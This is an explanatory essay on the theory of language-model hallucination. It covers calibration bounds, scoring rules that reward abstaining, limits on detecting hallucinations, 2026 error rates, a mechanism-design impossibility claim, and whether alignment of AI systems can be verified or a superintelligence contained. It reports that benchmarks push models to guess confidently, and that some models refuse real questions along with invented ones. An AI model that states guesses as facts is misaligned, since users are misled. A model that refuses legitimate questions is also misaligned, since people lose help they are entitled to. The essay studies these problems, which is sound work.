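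Both results can be true because an infinite set of questions can have a tiny total probability. Suppose users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that is right about the first 20 questions and wrong about the rest makes infinitely many errors, but users encounter one only about once in a million questions. The diagonal argument concerns the number of questions a model gets wrong, while Suzuki and colleagues measure how often users ask them.

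The proof uses a program that memorizes its training examples and returns a blank for any other question. With enough examples, the program has memorized answers to nearly every question users are likely to ask. The proof assumes that every answer in the training data is acceptable and that the training questions come from the same distribution as the users' questions.

It also requires an impractical amount of data. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 4 × 10²⁸ possible questions of up to 20 characters. Suzuki and colleagues show that no training method can avoid this exponential growth in the worst case unless it assumes something about language or the facts. Their theorem therefore shows that infinitely many errors need not be frequent errors, but it gives no reason to expect rare errors from a realistic training set. They conclude only that when hallucinations cause trouble in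 practice, the cause is the data or the algorithm, not the diagonal argument.

This escape replaces a worst-case guarantee with an average-case one. That is reasonable for a help desk that gets the same questions every week, but less so when users ask about events after the training data ends or when someone is searching for questions the model gets wrong.

### Why true examples are not enough

A model that only repeats true training examples makes no false statements, but it produces nothing new. Wu, Grama and Szpankowski (2024), in *No Free Lunch*, study when a model can learn to make statements that are both new and true. They prove that learning can fail even if every training example is true, computation is unlimited, and the learner only has to choose between two finished models.

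In their construction, each statement is a number between 0 and 1. One model picks statements at random from the lower half of the range, and the other picks from the upper half. In one possible world, every statement in the lower half is true, along with, say, 100 million scattered statements in the upper half. In the other possible world, the halves swap roles. In both worlds, the training examples come equally from the true statements in each half.

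A thousand examples will almost certainly include no repeats, and without repeats the two worlds produce data that look exactly alike. The learner therefore can't determine which model is right, and in at least one of the worlds it picks the wrong one about half the time. The wrong model hallucinates constantly, because 100 million separate points make up zero percent of a continuous range. A program that always outputs "I don't know" would avoid hallucinating, but it isn't one of the two options.

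To generalize safely, a learner needs to know something about what the facts could be. Wu and colleagues express this with the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. It is the largest number of statements for which every combination of true and false is possible. Statements of the form "this bridge can carry x tonnes", which are true up to some unknown limit, have a VC dimension of 1, because the bridge can't carry 20 tonnes and fail to carry 10. A learner that has been told truthfully that the bridge can carry 30 tonnes can safely say that it can carry 12, even if no example mentioned 12.

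Wu and colleagues prove that if the VC dimension is a finite number d, a learner free to output any model can keep its hallucination rate below ε and still be as informative as its source. The number of examples it needs is roughly proportional to d/ε, ignoring logarithmic factors. Assuming a finite VC dimension restricts the domain, as single-peakedness does, and the assumption is plausible for arithmetic or grammar, where rules connect one statement with another. It doesn't help with birthdays, because you can't infer one person's birthday from another's. The VC dimension is then the number of people, so the learner needs more examples than there are people to learn about.

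Even with the restriction, Wu and colleagues' general method is not computationally efficient, and a learner confined to a fixed set of models can still fail if its examples are uninformative. Suppose two sets of 100 statements have one statement in common, only one of the sets is the true one, and the source repeats only the shared statement. A learner that must choose between a model for each set may pick one that is wrong 99 percent of the time. Developers are in a similar position when they commit to an architecture before training. Wu and colleagues see human feedback after the initial training as one practical way to supply the missing factual knowledge.

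### Facts that appear only once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) quantifies the problem with birthdays. (This is Adam Tauman Kalai, not the Gil Kalai of the earlier sections.) The theorem assumes that the model is calibrated. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30 percent of the days given a 30 percent chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage. For a language model, Kalai and Vempala group the statements that the model produces with equal probability. If the model produces each of 1,000 statements with probability 1 in 10,000, that group should account for 10 percent of its output, and calibration requires the group to account for 10 percent of real text too.

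Pretraining, the first stage of training, pushes a model towards calibration because it rewards accurate prediction of text. But new text always contains some facts that weren't in the training data, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday. A calibrated model has to produce unseen statements about as often as they appear in new text. It can't distinguish the true ones from the far more numerous false ones, so nearly all the unseen statements it produces are hallucinations.

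Alan Turing found a way to estimate the share of unseen facts, which I. J. Good published in 1953. It is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the data, divided by the number of examples. If a fifth of the facts collected so far are one-offs, about a fifth of the next batch will be new. With n training documents that each contain one fact, Kalai and Vempala prove that, with 99 percent confidence,

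hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / falsehoods) − 7/√n

Suppose a million documents record facts about people's lunches, 200,000 of those facts appear only once, and there are 100,000 plausible falsehoods for every fact. The last two terms of the bound are then 0.003 and 0.007, so a perfectly calibrated model must hallucinate at least 19 percent of the time when it writes about lunches. For a model with a miscalibration of 0.15, the minimum is 4 percent.

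The formula assumes that, given the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and have the same expected frequency. Without the second assumption, the error term grows with the size of the training set, and *Innovation* (2026) points out that a large enough set makes the bound vacuous. The bound also gives no useful information about birthdays, because there are only 364 wrong dates for each right one, which makes the third term 0.82.

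Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate about facts that appear many times in its training data, such as the titles of published articles, or about facts that follow rules, such as sums. They warn against reading their theorem as proof that hallucination is inevitable, since developers can give up calibration. Post-training already reduces calibration to some extent. On a multiple-choice test, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

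### Recognizing a true statement

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends this result to models that respond to questions and can say "I don't know". It starts from the idea that producing true statements is at least as hard as recognizing them.

To make this precise, they define a test in which half of the statements are valid ones from the training source and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take the test. It accepts a statement if its own probability of producing that statement is above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors, and rejects it otherwise. If V is the number of valid statements, then

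error rate in the model's output ≥ 2 × error rate on the test − V/E − δ

where δ is the model's miscalibration at that one cut-off.

The proof considers the two kinds of mistake on the test separately. The probability that the model produces any given error it wrongly accepts is above 1/E, so if it accepts a tenth of all errors, they make up at least a tenth of its output. Statements below this cut-off make up the same share of a calibrated model's output as wrongly rejected valid statements do of real text. The valid statements below the cut-off make up at most V/E of the model's output, so the rest of that share must be errors. The factor of 2 appears because each kind of statement makes up only half of the test.

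When the facts follow no pattern, this method gives Kalai and Vempala's result again, with a smaller correction for falsehoods. For birthdays, the correction is 2/364 instead of 0.82. If 20 percent of the birthdays in a very large training set appear only once, a calibrated model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

Other errors come from the model's design and can disappear with a better design. A trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two, must complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" the same way, because both end in "out of". The right completions are "her mind" and "his mind", so the model is wrong at least half the time. In ten trials, the language model DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step before answering, spells out the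 word and correctly counts one D.

Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have had only the first stage of training. A system that answers from a database of questions and answers or with a calculator, and otherwise replies "I don't know", never hallucinates. It is badly calibrated as a model of text, but that doesn't matter to someone who wants correct answers. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* makes the same point for general readers, and adds that accuracy will never reach 100 percent because some questions are unanswerable.

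### When "I don't know" is the best answer

Kalai and colleagues attribute models' continued guessing, despite how easy it is to abstain, to the way developers test them. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a wild guess has a better expected score than abstaining. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for abstaining and one may give partial credit.

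They propose to state a confidence threshold t in the instructions and to take away t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. "I don't know" still scores zero. A model whose answer has probability c of being right can expect

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is positive exactly when c is above t. The expected scores look like this:

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Threshold 50% (lose 1) | Threshold 75% (lose 3) | Threshold 90% (lose 9) |
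|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.40 | −0.20 | −1.40 | −5.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Because the instructions state the threshold, a single model can do best at every threshold by answering only when its confidence exceeds the one stated. If the penalty were hidden, a cautious model would score best under some penalties and a bold one under others. (Kalai and colleagues list a penalty of 2 for the 75 percent threshold, but their formula gives 3.)

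Under this rule, abstaining improves a model's score only if the model can judge its own chances of being right. A model that is 90 percent confident but right only 60 percent of the time will answer at the 75 percent threshold and lose an average of 0.6 points per question. Training on such scores may teach better judgment. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found in experiments with several models that a moderate reward for "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without severely hurting performance, particularly in larger models.

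Avoiding false statements is harder in longer texts. If a biography contains 20 independent statements and the model is 99 percent sure of each, there is an 18 percent chance that at least one is false. The model would have to leave out doubtful details rather than decline the whole request, and grading each response as right, wrong or "I don't know" is a poor measure of how well it does this. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the later version in *Nature*, again traces false statements to both next-word training and tests that reward accuracy alone.

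### Detecting hallucinations from outside

A developer who can't stop a model from hallucinating might hope to detect when it does. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) study a detector for this in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*. The detector receives one true statement after another and can check, for any statement, whether the model would make it. It is given a list of possible worlds, each with its own set of true statements, but not told which world is real. It may revise its verdict on whether the model ever says anything false, but it must eventually settle on the right one.

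A detector that sees only true statements often cannot tell whether a model is hallucinating. Suppose a model claims, for every whole number n, that a certain television series has an nth episode. The series may have ended or may go on forever, and the detector is shown only episodes that exist. If it keeps seeing the same 50, it must eventually treat the series as over and flag the model as hallucinating. An adversary can then release a 51st episode, wait for the detector to flag the model again, release a 52nd, and so on forever. In that case the series never ends and all the model's claims were true, but the detector never stops flagging it.

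Karbasi and colleagues prove that detection from true statements is possible for exactly those lists of worlds in which a learner could eventually identify the real one. E. Mark Gold introduced this identification problem in 1967, and Dana Angluin later showed that few lists allow it. Some do. If the true statements are the multiples of an unknown number, the greatest common divisor of the examples eventually reveals that number. (Karbasi and colleagues mistakenly give this as a case where detection fails.)

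Labelling errors makes detection possible for every countable list of worlds. The detector eventually receives every possible statement, labelled true or false, and flags the model once it finds a statement labelled false that the model would make. In the example, the label "false" on "there is a 51st episode" provides the information the detector needs. This escape works by adding information, as graded ballots do in voting.

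The guarantee is weak in practice because it holds only in the limit. A model that hallucinates will be caught eventually, but nobody knows when, so finding no hallucinations so far doesn't show that there are none. The labels must also be correct and eventually cover everything the model might say. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labelled errors a detector needs and what happens if some labels are wrong. They also suggest the easier goal of detecting only whether hallucinations exceed some tolerable level.

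### Error rates in 2026

Published hallucination rates need care, because they often measure willingness to abstain as much as knowledge. On AA-Omniscience, a factual benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the rate is the share of questions a model failed to answer correctly on which it gave a wrong answer instead of admitting ignorance. Suppose a model faces 100 questions. It has a 96 percent chance of being right on 50 of them, 60 percent on 30 and 20 percent on the other 20. The same knowledge can produce very different rates:

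| When the model answers | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 70 | 30 | 0 | 100% |
| Above 50% confidence | 66 | 14 | 20 | 41% |
| Above 75% confidence | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |

Real models differ as widely. In June 2026, *Bigger models are not the way* (arrowtsx.dev, 2026) listed rates of 94 percent for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 86 percent for GPT-5.5, 48 percent for Claude Fable 5 and 28 percent for GLM-5.2. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reported that by November Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had reached 4.2 percent on an updated version of the benchmark, the lowest rate among models that answered at least 45 percent of the questions correctly. If the definition of the rate is unchanged, Gemini gave wrong answers to at most 2.3 percent of all the questions, but it may have left more than half of them unanswered.

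Many of the remaining errors concern facts for which the theorems set no minimum error rate. Voss also reports that by June 2026 a public tracker had found 1,598 US court cases involving citations made up by AI, compared with about 200 a year earlier. Real court decisions are on public record, so a lawyer or a program can look them up. The same is true of software packages, the ready-made components that programmers download by name. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested five models on about 40,000 responses each and found that between 3.6 and 5.0 percent of the packages they named did not exist. The lowest rate had not improved since a similar study of 2024 models, where it was also 3.6 percent.

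Models also fail on questions that aren't obscure. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam measures the share of easy questions that a model answers correctly every time. Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that the best model scored 92.4 percent.

Abstaining lowers error rates but leaves more requests unanswered. In the package study, GPT-5.4-mini had the highest share of invented packages among those it named, but the lowest share of responses containing an invented package (2.2 percent), mainly because it refused 31.5 percent of the requests. *PhantomBench* (2026), which tests mostly small open models on concepts that do not exist, found hallucination rates from 7 percent for Llama 3.1 8B to 73 percent for Gemma 3. The models that most often declined to explain invented concepts also tended to decline more often when the concept was real.

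## A mechanism-design theorem about truthful answers

The theorems in the previous section trace false statements to uncomputable demands, limited training data or the way developers grade models. In *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, Karpowicz (2025) looks instead at how a model combines information from its parts. The argument comes from mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to get people to reveal what only they know. The economics also helps to explain why a 2026 revision narrows the paper's claims considerably.

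### Taxes that make honesty pay

Suppose three housemates are deciding whether to buy a piano. After paying a third of the price, each would gain or lose the amount in the second column:

| Housemate | Value of the piano | Total value to the other two | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 | −$30 | $30 |
| 2 | $30 | −$10 | $10 |
| 3 | −$60 | $80 | $0 |

The values add up to $20, so the group gains by buying it. But if the housemates just add up the numbers people report, housemate 3 can stop the purchase by claiming to lose $1,000.

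The Clarke tax removes this temptation by charging anyone whose report changes the decision the amount that the change costs everyone else. Sun and colleagues' payments for departments that share a model work the same way. Without housemate 1, the other two would reject the piano because buying it would leave them $30 worse off in total, so housemate 1 pays $30. Housemate 3 could stop the purchase by claiming to lose $80 or more, but would then pay $80 to avoid a loss of $60.

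The taxes total $40 and must go to someone outside the house. The three gain $20 from the piano but lose $40 in tax, so as a group they end up $20 worse off than if they had never considered buying one.

Sharing out the tax would bring back the reason to lie. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, give an example in which two people split the tax equally. One values a project at 1, and the other reports 10. If the first person reports −8 instead of 1, the project still goes ahead, but the second person's report is now decisive, so they pay a tax of 8. The first person gets half of that and ends up with 5 instead of 1.

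### The Green–Laffont theorem

The Clarke tax is one of a family of payment rules named after the economist Theodore Groves:

payment by person i = hᵢ − total value of the decision to everyone else

Here hᵢ can be any amount that depends only on the other people's reports. Green and Laffont (1977), in *Characterization of Satisfactory Mechanisms for the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods*, showed that when people may have any values, every strategyproof mechanism that always makes the decision with the highest total value must use payments of this form.

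No choice of the hᵢ makes such payments add up to zero in every case. For two people, balance requires

h₁(person 2's report) + h₂(person 1's report) = G

where G is the total value of the best decision. Suppose each person's value may be $40 or −$10. Then G is $80 if both have the high value, $30 if only one does, and $0 if neither does. Add the cases where the two agree and subtract the cases where they differ. On the left, every term appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the result is zero. On the right, it is 80 + 0 − 30 − 30 = 20. For larger groups, a similar alternating sum runs over all the combinations of reports.

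One form of the Green–Laffont theorem shows that no mechanism can always choose an efficient outcome, make honesty each participant's best strategy whatever others do, and also balance its budget.

### How economists get round it

Balance is possible when values are restricted in certain ways. If $40 and −$10 were the only values anyone could have, the two people could follow the rule of buying the piano unless both objected. Nobody would have a reason to lie, so no payments would be needed. The theorem requires a richer range of values than this.

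A more useful restriction applies when three housemates choose a temperature and each one's discomfort, in dollars, is the square of the distance from their ideal. The average of the three ideals minimizes total discomfort. Averaging normally rewards exaggeration, but payments that sum to zero can prevent it here. Each housemate pays the total discomfort of the other two, minus two-thirds of the squared gap between those two people's ideals. If the ideals are 17, 20 and 23 degrees, the housemates choose 20, the two at the extremes pay $3 each, and the one in the middle receives $6. The payments can sum to zero because total discomfort at the average is a sum of terms that each depend on only two people's ideals, and each term can be offset in the third person's payment, which is impossible with only two housemates.

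Someone with no stake in the decision can also absorb an imbalance. If a landlord who doesn't care about the piano collects the $40, the four payments add up to zero and everyone's incentives stay the same.

In 1979, Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet, and separately Kenneth Arrow, restored balance by requiring honesty to be best only on average. Suppose two housemates each have a value that is equally likely to be anywhere from −$100 to $100. Each pays the other

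(own report² − other's report²) / 400

so the payments always cancel. If the reports are $80 and −$40, the first housemate pays the second $12. Honesty is best for someone who knows only the probabilities. But if the first housemate knew that the other would report −$40, reporting $41 would still get the piano and cost only about 20 cents.

People may also be unwilling to take part in this scheme. A housemate who would lose $100 pays about $17 on average, and would rather stay out if refusing blocked the purchase. Grüner, in *Public Goods, Participation Constraints and Democracy*, points out that refusal might instead lead to a majority vote. An efficient mechanism may leave everyone at least as well off on average as that vote would. Laffont and Maskin (1982), in *Nash and dominant strategy implementation*, describe encouraging results for another weaker standard, which requires each person's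 strategy to be best only against the strategies that others actually use.

A group can also keep strict honesty and return most of the money to its members. Suppose ten neighbours bid for a parking space, and the top bids are $100, $90 and $85. The highest bidder wins and pays $90. Each neighbour then receives a tenth of the second-highest bid among the other nine, which is $8.50 for the top two bidders and $9 for everyone else. Nobody's bid affects their own rebate, so honest bidding is still the best strategy. Only $1 of the $90 is left over.

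### Attention heads as bidders

A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, contains many attention heads, each of which picks out information from the text so far. Karpowicz treats these heads and other components as bidders in an "auction of ideas". Each component has private knowledge and values an answer by how well it fits that knowledge. In place of a tax, each makes an "information contribution", which may be positive or negative. Karpowicz asks for four properties:

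- Truthfulness: reporting its knowledge accurately is each component's best strategy, whatever the others do.
- Conservation of information: the contributions add up to zero, as payments do in a balanced budget.
- Participation: a component with relevant knowledge never loses by taking part.
- Optimality: among the answers that accessible knowledge supports, the model gives the one with the highest total value to the components, after subtracting a cost for omissions and fabrications.

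In 2025, Karpowicz concluded that no language model can have all four properties when a question requires it to combine knowledge. That proof relied on the Clarke tax and so did not cover other payments in the Groves family. The revised proof covers the whole family but adds conditions, and Karpowicz now writes that the theorem "asserts nothing unconditional about every LLM or every query". The proof doesn't use participation, because the other three properties already conflict.

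### Contested knowledge

The conflict arises only if the components' knowledge is "contested", meaning that the alternating sum is not zero. In Karpowicz's illustration, an answer is worth the number of distinct relevant facts that the components reveal. Suppose two heads have one fact each. If the facts differ, the answer is worth 2 when both heads reveal theirs, 1 when only one does and 0 when neither does. The sum is 2 + 0 − 1 − 1 = 0, so the contributions can balance. If both heads have the same fact, the answer is worth only 1 when both reveal it. The sum is 1 + 0 − 1 − 1 = −1, so the contributions can't balance.

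Knowledge is contested in this sense when heads share it, even if they don't disagree. For example, two heads that both encode a drug's dangerous side effect meet the condition. Contested knowledge is therefore a strange explanation of hallucination, since storing a true fact twice seems more likely to help a model than to mislead it.

The condition is also hard to meet, because in this illustration every component must hold the same fact. Three heads whose facts overlap only in pairs can balance, like the three housemates choosing a temperature. A single idle component restores balance, for the same reason the landlord did. Large models have many heads, so some are probably unrelated to a given fact, and Karpowicz treats it as a hypothesis that real transformers have no idle component. The conflict also disappears if one available answer can express all the relevant truth, because that answer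 is best whatever the components report. Developers might try to train components whose knowledge doesn't overlap, which Karpowicz suggests as a testable idea.

Karpowicz accepts that requiring honesty only on average would restore balance here too. Relaxing the requirement loses little for language models, because training reduces a model's average loss over a large body of text. It doesn't train any component to perform best against every conceivable behaviour of the others. The strict standard protects people from opponents who might do anything, which attention heads don't face.

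### Disagreement about the outcome

A separate theorem covers models that average probability forecasts from their components. Each component's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened, so a component minimizes its expected loss by forecasting honestly. Karpowicz assigns each component its share of the average loss, then subtracts the combined forecast's loss from the total. The result is zero only if all the components gave the actual outcome the same probability.

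Suppose two equally weighted components assign probabilities of 90 and 10 percent to the true answer. Their losses are 0.11 and 2.30, an average of 1.20. The combined forecast is 50 percent, with a loss of 0.69, so the gap is 0.51. This gap measures how much better the combined forecast scores than its components do on average. Karpowicz calls it excess confidence, although a 50 percent forecast is hardly overconfident. If both components instead assign the true answer only 10 percent, the gap is zero, yet the model will probably say something false.

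Changing the account removes the imbalance without affecting honesty. Each component's incentive to be honest comes from its own loss, so we can set the entry for the combined forecast to cancel the components' total. This entry has the same role as the landlord. The housemates' problem is harder because they have to balance the payments among themselves.

### A gap that depends on the bookkeeping

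The last of the three theorems applies to a simplified transformer. Each of its channels, such as an attention head, gives every possible next word a score called a logit. The model adds up the logits, takes exponentials and scales the results to get probabilities. Karpowicz converts each channel's logits into probabilities separately, charges the channel its loss and subtracts the loss of the final prediction. The imbalance is

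gap = (sum of log Z_c over all channels) − log Z

where Z_c is the sum of the exponentials of channel c's logits, and Z is the same sum for the combined logits. With at least two channels and two words, the gap is always positive. Suppose two channels each give two words a logit of 0. Every Z is 2, so the gap is log 2, or 0.69, although the channels contain no information and the final prediction is an even split. Adding a third blank channel doubles the gap.

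Karpowicz works through an example of a tiny transformer continuing "The quick brown". The model correctly gives "fox" the highest probability, 31.6 percent. With four channels, the gap is 5.56. Of this, 5.27 depends only on the number of channels and how spread out the final probabilities are, and 0.30 measures how much the channels disagree. Counting the two attention heads as one channel lowers the gap to about 3.73 but changes none of the probabilities.

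Karpowicz acknowledges that redrawing the channels changes the gap without changing the output, and that excess confidence doesn't imply a false answer. The gap is therefore not a property of the model's behaviour and can't force the model to say anything false. Developers could reduce it by relabelling parts of the network, which wouldn't help users, whereas the housemates can't recover their $40 by relabelling anything. For a fixed number of channels, the larger part of the gap also grows as the final prediction becomes less certain, so a high value doesn't indicate a confident model.

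### Incentives and conservation

The housemates might lie because they want different things and can choose what to report. Attention heads don't choose what to report. Training adjusts them together to reduce a single loss, so if we attribute a goal to them, it is most naturally a shared one. People who share a goal don't need a tax to keep them honest, since a lie could only lead to a decision the liar also likes less.

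Karpowicz defends the components' utilities as a way to explain why training activates some paths through a network and not others. Economists often build models of this kind, but applying the theorem to a real network would require showing that its components behave as if they had these utilities and payments, which Karpowicz leaves to later work. The incentives to guess that Kalai and colleagues describe are easier to observe, because they come from the way developers grade whole models. The economic assumptions would fit better if several companies' AI systems earned money for contributing to a joint answer, since their owners could gain by misreporting.

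It is also unclear why anyone should want information to be conserved in this sense, whereas housemates want a balanced budget because an unbalanced one costs them money. Karpowicz suggests that the contributions might correspond to attention, which each head divides into shares that add up to one, but presents this only as a proposal. A balanced account also does not prevent fabrication. In one of Karpowicz's examples, one component supplies one fact, another supplies two, and a third absorbs them into the answer, for a total of 1 + 2 − 3 = 0. The total would still be zero if all three facts were false.

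A stricter form of conservation, under which a chain of reasoning may add no relevant information, would make models useless for many tasks. Karpowicz proves that no step in such a chain can contribute anything. But someone who asks how many days are between two dates, for example, wants a number the question doesn't contain. Karpowicz therefore considers strict conservation suitable for database queries but too restrictive for reasoning.

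An example from the 2025 version suggests that users may not need all four properties. Someone asks how talks between two countries ended, and the model's only information is that the talks took place and that one country wanted a trade agreement. It could reply that the countries were negotiating a trade agreement but that it has no information about the outcome. Karpowicz grants that this reply is truthful and uses the available knowledge, and objects only that people may find it irritating and unsatisfying.

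### Checking support instead of truth

Karpowicz's more practical proposal is to check whether an answer follows from supplied evidence. Someone chooses the evidence, such as a set of vetted documents, and the permitted ways of reasoning from it. An answer is grounded if each of its claims appears in the evidence or follows from it by permitted steps. If the answer contains a finite number of claims and a program can decide whether each one follows, the program can check whether the whole answer is grounded without access to the truth.

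A model's source documents can fail to support a true answer or can support a false one. Suppose someone asks for the capital of Australia, and the documents cover only the country's population and largest cities. "Canberra" is true but unsupported. The model relied on its memory, which could just as easily produce a falsehood about another country. Now suppose a document wrongly states that water boils at 100°C at every altitude. An answer that repeats this figure for the summit of Everest is supported but false, because water boils there at about 70°C.

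The proposal adds information and changes the goal. The detector that Karbasi and colleagues studied needs labelled falsehoods because it is meant to establish whether a model's statements are true. An evidence check doesn't need those labels, but it can't find errors in the evidence. This tradeoff is reasonable for a lawyer who wants every quotation to come from the case file, or a nurse who wants doses from the hospital's guidelines. The check helps much less with a question that no trusted document covers.

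The guarantee also requires the evidence and the permitted reasoning to be simple enough for a program to decide what follows from them. A program can do this for a table of doses and some basic arithmetic, but no program can decide in general what follows from the axioms of arithmetic. Karpowicz proves that a checker that works for every possible claim must in effect be able to determine everything the evidence implies. The theory also assumes that new evidence never overturns an earlier conclusion, whereas a hospital may withdraw a guideline. Before the theory can be applied, a person or program has to divide ordinary prose into separate claims without changing their meaning.

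Karpowicz considers a system that retrieves passages from trusted documents, shows them to the user unaltered, and then has a model summarize them. The user can compare the summary with its sources, but the search may miss a relevant passage. The summary may also describe one event as causing another when the passages only mention both. The user can catch that error only by understanding the passages and being willing to check a fluent summary against them.

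## Can alignment be verified?

No program can predict what every other program will do, just as no program can decide in general whether a statement follows from the axioms of arithmetic. The limit on prediction matters to a developer who wants to know before release that an AI system will never do harm.

### One test for every program

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops or runs forever. This is the halting problem. Suppose someone claims to have written a checker that solves it. We can write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite, looping forever if the checker predicts that it will stop, and stopping if the checker predicts that it will loop. The checker is wrong about this program. (Xu and colleagues' theorem about hallucination uses the same diagonal argument.)

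Testing a program for harm is no easier. For any program T, we can write a new program that runs T in isolation and then, if T stops, does something harmful. The new program does harm exactly when T stops, so a test that could determine whether any given program does harm would also solve the halting problem.

Henry Gordon Rice generalized this in 1953. His theorem covers any property that some programs have and others lack, and that depends only on what a program does, not on how it is written. No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has such a property. To see why, suppose a program that runs forever without answering lacks the property, and let G be a program that has it. Given any program T, we can write a new program that runs T and then, if T stops, behaves like G. The new program has the property exactly when T stops, so an algorithm that decided the property could also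 decide whether T stops. If the program that never answers has the property, the same argument works with a G that lacks it.

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues applied these results to a hypothetical AI far more intelligent than any human. They assumed that the AI could run any program and that its input could be as complex as the state of the world. They concluded that no algorithm can contain the AI under a strict definition of containment, which requires a control program to stop the AI whenever it would do harm and let it act whenever it would not. A control program that always blocks the AI prevents all the harm and fails only the second requirement.

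The theorem also concerns a single test for all programs. Every proposed test fails on some program, but no program defeats every test, because for any one program, either the test that always answers "safe" or the test that always answers "unsafe" is right, and the difficulty is proving which. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives the example of a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens a safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program never opens the safe if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which the paper describes as an open problem. A proof of the conjecture would verify this program without providing a test for any others.

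Developers can also verify restricted classes of programs. Alfonseca and colleagues accept this for applications such as train scheduling, but argue that it can't help with a superintelligence, which would be written in a language that can express any program. However, some programs in such a language are still easy to verify. A programmer can prove that a sorting routine works even if the same language can express Goldbach's conjecture. The theorem is more relevant to an AI agent that will run any code a user supplies, because the agent's behaviour then includes that of every program.

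### Building from verified parts

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) proposes restricting the class of programs in advance. Developers would start with a few simple models proven to be aligned and a few operations proven to preserve alignment. Any system built from these in a finite number of steps is also aligned, and there are infinitely many such systems. The proposal also requires every system to halt, so that there is always an output to judge.

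The simplest construction is a filter. A "judge" program examines the input and the model's output. If the judge approves, the system returns the output. Otherwise, it returns a stock reply that the judge is known to accept. This works for any model that always halts, however badly its developers trained it.

The guarantee from Melo and colleagues depends on a program that encodes human values and correctly judges whether any output is acceptable for a given input. They assume that this program already exists and that every input has at least one acceptable output. They acknowledge that writing the program is the main practical difficulty. For a model that outputs a probability, the program need only check that the number is between 0 and 1, but for a chatbot that recommends drug doses, it must encode medical knowledge. Melo and colleagues leave the application to language models for later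 work.

Agents cause a further problem because they call a model repeatedly, and the loop may run forever even if every call halts and satisfies the judge. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a fixed number of steps. This makes the agent halt, but the judge must assess whole sequences of actions, since a hundred bank transfers can empty an account even if each one looks harmless.

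Even if a program always halts, its alignment can be undecidable when its inputs can be any length. For example, a program could take a number n, run another program T for n steps, and do harm if T has halted by then. This program always halts, but deciding whether any n leads to harm requires deciding whether T ever halts, which is the halting problem. The decidable case that Melo and colleagues describe therefore also fixes the input length, so a computer can in principle try every input.

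### Finite but too large to check

Real language models meet both conditions for a single response if their developers limit its length. They accept a limited amount of text, called the context window, and store numbers with finite precision. But testing every input is impossible in practice. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), there are 10^5,000 possible prompts of 1,000 tokens, compared with about 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

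Limiting a program's memory also makes it possible to check whether the program will ever do harm, but the check can take impractically long. A program with m bits of memory, including its place in the code, has at most 2^m states. If it receives no new input and has done no harm after 2^m steps, it has returned to an earlier state and will never do harm. Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that is always right about such programs needs roughly 2^m steps, up to a constant factor, for some of them. For 300 bits, 2^m is about 10^90.

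Cleverer methods can verify some systems without checking every case, but probably not all systems. Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, notes that Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to deployed language models, because their context and precision are finite. The relevant result is instead that verifying even simple properties of neural networks is NP-hard. Like the NP-hardness of manipulating some voting rules, this result concerns the worst case, so a particular network may be much easier to verify.

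### Sound, complete and fast

Agarwal considers three demands on a verifier. It is sound if it never certifies a misaligned system, complete if it never rejects an aligned one, and tractable if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the system's size. Agarwal argues that no verifier can meet all three demands, although each pair is achievable:

- Exhaustive solvers are sound and complete for some properties of bounded networks, but can take exponential time.
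- Tools that calculate rough limits on a network's outputs are sound and fast, but fail to certify some aligned systems.
- A verifier that approves everything is complete and fast.

In a one-dimensional example, a system receives a number between 0 and 1, and outputs 1 if the number is above a threshold θ and 0 otherwise. It counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05, so that it outputs 1 for at least 95 percent of inputs. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 differ only on inputs between those numbers. A verifier that never tests such an input can't distinguish the aligned system from the misaligned one, so to be sound it must reject both.

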